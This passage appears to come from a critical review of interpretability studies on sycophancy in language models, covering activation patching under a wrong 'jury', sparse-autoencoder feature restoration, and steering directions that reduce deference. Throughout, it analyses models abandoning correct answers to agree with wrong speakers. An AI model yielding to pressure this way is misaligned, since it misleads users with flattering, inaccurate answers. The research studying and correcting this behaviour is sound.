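3. Run the pressured prompt again, but overwrite the last-token activation at that layer with the saved clean one. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
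4. Record the probability of the correct letter again. The rise since step 2 is the amount restored.
5. Repeat this for other layers and average over the questions.

The intervention changes only the last token's activation. Every other token keeps its activation from the pressured prompt, so attention in the remaining layers can still bring in information from the jury's text.

The jury had lowered the average probability of the correct letter by 0.764. Patching at layers 10 to 12 restored none of this loss, while patching restored 0.289 at layer 14 and 0.668 at layer 16. From layer 18 on, it restored about 0.74, or 96.8% of the loss. Mistral-7B showed the same rise between layers 14 and 18.

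Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that all the corruption happens by layer 18. The result is good evidence that the last-token activation determines the answer from that layer on, since the later layers don't bring back the jury's letter. It also supports measuring yield at layer 25 to read the letter the model is about to give. But some of the plateau is guaranteed, because the next token depends only on the last-token activation at the final layer, and patching there must restore everything. The informative part of the curve is therefore where it starts to rise.

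They also patched only what attention or only what the MLP adds at a single layer. At layer 14, attention alone restored 0.230 and the MLP −0.017. At layer 17, the figures were 0.547 and −0.012. So attention carries the effect, and the MLPs contribute almost nothing. (They write that patching the full activation does five to ten times as much as patching a single layer's additions at layers 15 to 18. At layer 17 the ratio can't be much above 1.4, and their appendix names layers 14 and 17 as the places where the change occurs.)

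### Corruption or the arrival of an answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo take layers 14 to 18 to be where pressure corrupts the model's reasoning. These could also just be the layers where any answer, right or wrong, reaches the last token. Their probes on clean prompts point that way:

| Layers | Accuracy of clean probes, no suffix, % | Probability restored by patching, with suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 30.5 | – |
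| 9–12 | 33.2 (layer 9) | about 0 (layers 10–12) |
| 14 | 40.8 | 0.289 |
| 16 | – | 0.668 |
| 18–19 | 79.5 (layer 19) | about 0.74 |
| 24–25 | 77.0 (layer 24) | about 0.74 |
| 32 | 78.8 | – |

Always guessing the most common letter would be right about 30.5% of the time, so the letter is barely readable before layer 14 and about as readable at layer 19 as at any later layer. These prompts contain no jury. The two columns come from different token positions, but Kumarappan and Mujoo report that the suffixed prompts show the same rise in the middle layers.

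Suppose attention always writes the answer letter into the last token between layers 14 and 18, and it writes D in the clean run and A in the pressured run. A patch at layer 12 then does nothing, because the clean vector doesn't contain a letter yet and the later layers still write A. A patch at layer 18 replaces A with D. The curve would look like this even if the model had settled on A much earlier, for instance while processing the jury's closing line. This is an inference from the published numbers, and Kumarappan and Mujoo don't discuss it.

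Attention can change a model's answer within a few layers even when the model is under no pressure, so this pattern is not a specific sign of pressure. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reordered the options of multiple-choice questions so that the correct letter changed, then patched the last-token activation from one version into the other. The predicted letter switched within one to three middle layers, mainly because of attention. In Olmo 7B Instruct, the key layer was 24 of 32, and a single attention head accounted for most of its effect. The MLPs raised the scores of all the options without favouring one. The paper describes similar mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though the key layers differ between models.

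Other patching results in *Not Just RLHF* fit both interpretations. Kumarappan and Mujoo repeated the experiment with zero to four wrong jurors, in both user and assistant turns. Wherever pressure had an effect, restoration rose over the same layers, and only the height of the curve differed. They infer that one circuit handles all these cases, but the same pattern would appear if every answer arrived at those layers.

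They also patched activations between two pressured prompts, one with three wrong jurors and one where one of the three argued for the correct answer instead. On 50 questions, copying activations from the prompt with the dissenter into the unanimous one at layers 14 to 18 raised the probability of the correct letter from 0.176 to 0.599. Copying in the other direction lowered it from 0.842 to 0.595. This shows that a dissenter changes what reaches the last token, but it doesn't show how the dissenter does so.

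In the named-jury prompt, the question and options come before the jury's text, and a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the clean prompt opens with the same words, the activations over the question are identical in both runs. The jury's text therefore can't change anything the model computes there about the correct answer, so pressure must act through the later tokens. Patching the tokens of the jury's text and its closing line would show more about where this happens.

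A simple control would be to run the reordering experiment in Llama on the same 400 questions. If the new letter took over between layers 14 and 18 with no jury present, that window would be a feature of answering in general. If it took over at clearly different layers, pressure would probably act at a separate site in the model.

### Restoring clean features and subtracting the mean change

The other two interventions change only part of the activation. One uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features seem to respond to a recognisable topic or structure. Kumarappan and Mujoo used a public autoencoder from the company Goodfire for Llama's layer 19. It has 65,536 features and uses 91 at a time. They took the 100 features that changed most under pressure and held each at its mean value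 on clean prompts while the model processed the named-jury prompt. The autoencoder's rewriting is imperfect and by itself lowered the probability of the wrong target by 9.4 points, so they measured all effects from that lower baseline.

The other intervention, mentioned earlier, subtracts four times the mean pressure direction, which is the average change that pressure causes at layer 25.

| Intervention | Change in probability of the wrong target, points | Change in probability of the correct letter, points |
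|---|---|---|
| Restore features that rose under pressure | −2.3 | +0.3 |
| Restore features that fell under pressure | −15.6 | +1.8 |
| Restore both kinds | −21.9 | +3.5 |
| Subtract the mean pressure direction | −32.5 | +10.5 |

The first three rows come from 50 questions. Restoring the features that fell under pressure had a large effect, while restoring those that rose had very little. Most of the features that fell under every strong form of pressure normally respond to ordinary humanities questions. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude from these results that pressure mainly suppresses features of clean reasoning instead of switching on a circuit for sycophancy. Most of the probability taken from the target went to the other two wrong letters. They think the correct answer stays suppressed and the model chooses among the remaining letters.

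This may be right, but the method would struggle to detect a signal that pressure adds for the target. A feature that responds to the letter A falls under pressure on questions where A was correct and rises on questions where A is the target. With random targets, the two changes roughly cancel when averaged across questions. If Kumarappan and Mujoo ranked features by average change, as their description suggests, they would tend to miss the features involved in the switch from one letter to another. In that case, the weak effect of restoring the features that rose is not good evidence that pressure adds no signal for the target.

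The averaging may also explain more simply why the correct letter recovered so little. A feature's mean over all clean prompts doesn't depend on which letter is correct for a given question, and neither does the mean pressure direction. Both interventions can therefore weaken the support for the target, but neither can specify the correct letter. Patching the whole activation can, and from layer 18 on it raised the correct letter's probability by about 74 points, compared with 3.5 points for the feature intervention. Setting each feature to its value on the same question's clean prompt would be a fairer test.

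Another difficulty is that the answer has already changed by layer 19, so some features may have fallen because the model was about to give a different answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo acknowledge that four to eight of the 31 features they labelled respond to a particular answer letter or subject.

### Suppression and below-chance probes

The frozen probes' accuracy fell below chance under pressure. This seems at first to conflict with suppression, because only weakening the correct answer would be expected to move accuracy towards chance, not below it. Kumarappan and Mujoo call this pattern "substitution" and reserve "suppression" for the mechanism that produces it.

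The two are compatible if something else slightly favours the target. Suppose the model's scores are 5 for D, which is correct, and 0 for B and C, and that naming A in the prompt gives A a score of 2. After a softmax, D has a probability of 94% and A has 5%. If pressure then lowers only D's score, to 1, A rises to 61% and D falls to 22%. A probe that picks the highest score would choose A every time, so its accuracy would be zero even though A's score never changed.

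Suppression can explain why the correct answer loses, but the prompt must also favour the target over the other two wrong letters. Without that advantage, the target's average probability could not exceed one third. Subtracting the mean pressure direction lowered it by 32.5 points, so less than one point would remain, while the other wrong letters gained, which is hardly believable.

### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

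The direction that best detects a concept may be a poor one for steering the model (adding the direction to its activations), even when the concept clearly affects the output. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on a family of directions ranging from LDA to the plain mean difference. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using each direction both to classify texts and to steer the model.

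For truthfulness, they measured how much steering increased the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the shift from negative to positive words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". Stronger steering usually has a larger effect but also disrupts the model more, so to compare directions fairly, they measured each effect at the strength that changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount.

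Detection worked best with a ridge term about equal to the average within-class variance, where the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference. Steering worked best with a ridge term 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction computed with a ridge term equal to the average variance steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference.

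They then repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detecting directions were. In 55 of these, the two sets of near-best directions didn't overlap. The exception was truthfulness at Llama's layer 4, where the mean difference didn't increase truthfulness. The 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests. But the separation also held when detection and steering used matching texts, and in the four cases where rotating the activation instead of adding to it could reach the same level of disruption.

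It is less clear exactly where steering works best. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%, but with matching texts the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases. The maps may cause part of that loss.

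In another experiment, steering models towards "unknown" on factual questions made them decline to answer 18 to 44 points more often where they had made errors inconsistently, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had repeated an error confidently. Steering rarely produced a correct answer, even when the model had given one in another attempt. Similarly, the mean pressure direction moved Llama away from the wrong target much more than towards the right letter.

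### What this means for LDA

The two-dimensional example from earlier shows why a good direction for reading the answer can be a poor one for changing it. Moving an activation from the first centroid to the second requires a push of (2, 1), but LDA reads along (0.5, 4). A push of only (0.15, 1.23) along the LDA direction gives the activation the same LDA score as the second centroid, but moves the first coordinate less than a tenth of the way there. If later layers rely on that coordinate, the output will hardly change.

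Multiplying the LDA direction by the within-class variances, 4 and 0.25, gives back the mean difference, (2, 1). Sadeghi and Becker used this relation to explain their results. They assumed that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour, and predicted from this how steering would vary across the family. Their predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.91 or higher.

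If pushing Llama's activations along CleanLDA's directions left the answer unchanged, this would be only weak evidence that those directions are irrelevant. The success of the mean pressure direction doesn't validate CleanLDA either, because that direction separates pressured prompts from clean ones, while CleanLDA separates answer letters.

A closer test would use the letters' average positions in all 4,096 dimensions. If the correct letter is D and the target is A, the test would add the mean of the clean D activations minus the mean of the clean A activations. Unlike the mean pressure direction, this difference is specific to the correct letter. The control would add the difference between the means for two unrelated letters, at a strength that disrupts neutral text equally.

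The mean difference is a sensible first choice for such a test, but it isn't always the best. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows. The mean-difference direction separated the cases best, but steering with it scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with an average of four logistic probe directions scored 0.530. A failed intervention is also inconclusive. The injections that Ni and Zou tried had no effect in Gemma, although the unstated fact was about as readable there as in the larger Qwen model.

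### Steering that also weakens true agreement

A direction can also change the behaviour it targets without being specific to that behaviour. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct opposing user opinions on 25 topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Agreeing with both opinions is a sign of sycophancy. Buchan then steered the model with the mean difference between layer 8 activations before disagreement and before agreement.

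Steering cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. The effect on facts depended on the prompt. When the prompt was neutral instead of asking the model to act as a friend, and the steering was weaker, agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%. A standard test that presents only the false side of each fact would have missed this drop, because the model already rejected nearly all the false statements.

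Sycophantic and factual agreement were distinguishable in the activations. Their main directions of variation overlapped about half as much as those of random splits of the same data (0.15 against 0.32). But the steering direction projected almost equally onto both. Buchan describes the distinction as readable but not writable, at least by this method. That description is fair, but the steering direction came from agreement and disagreement in general, so it wasn't chosen to separate the two kinds of agreement. Steering along the difference between them would be a more direct test. The study also covers only one model in depth.

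Kumarappan and Mujoo tested the mean pressure direction with jurors who were wrong, on questions that Llama could answer correctly on its own. Subtracting the direction might make the model resist bad arguments, or it might make the model ignore other speakers altogether. A further test could distinguish these by using questions that Llama first gets wrong and a jury that argues for the correct answer. If subtracting the direction also stopped the model from accepting those corrections, it would be removing deference in general.
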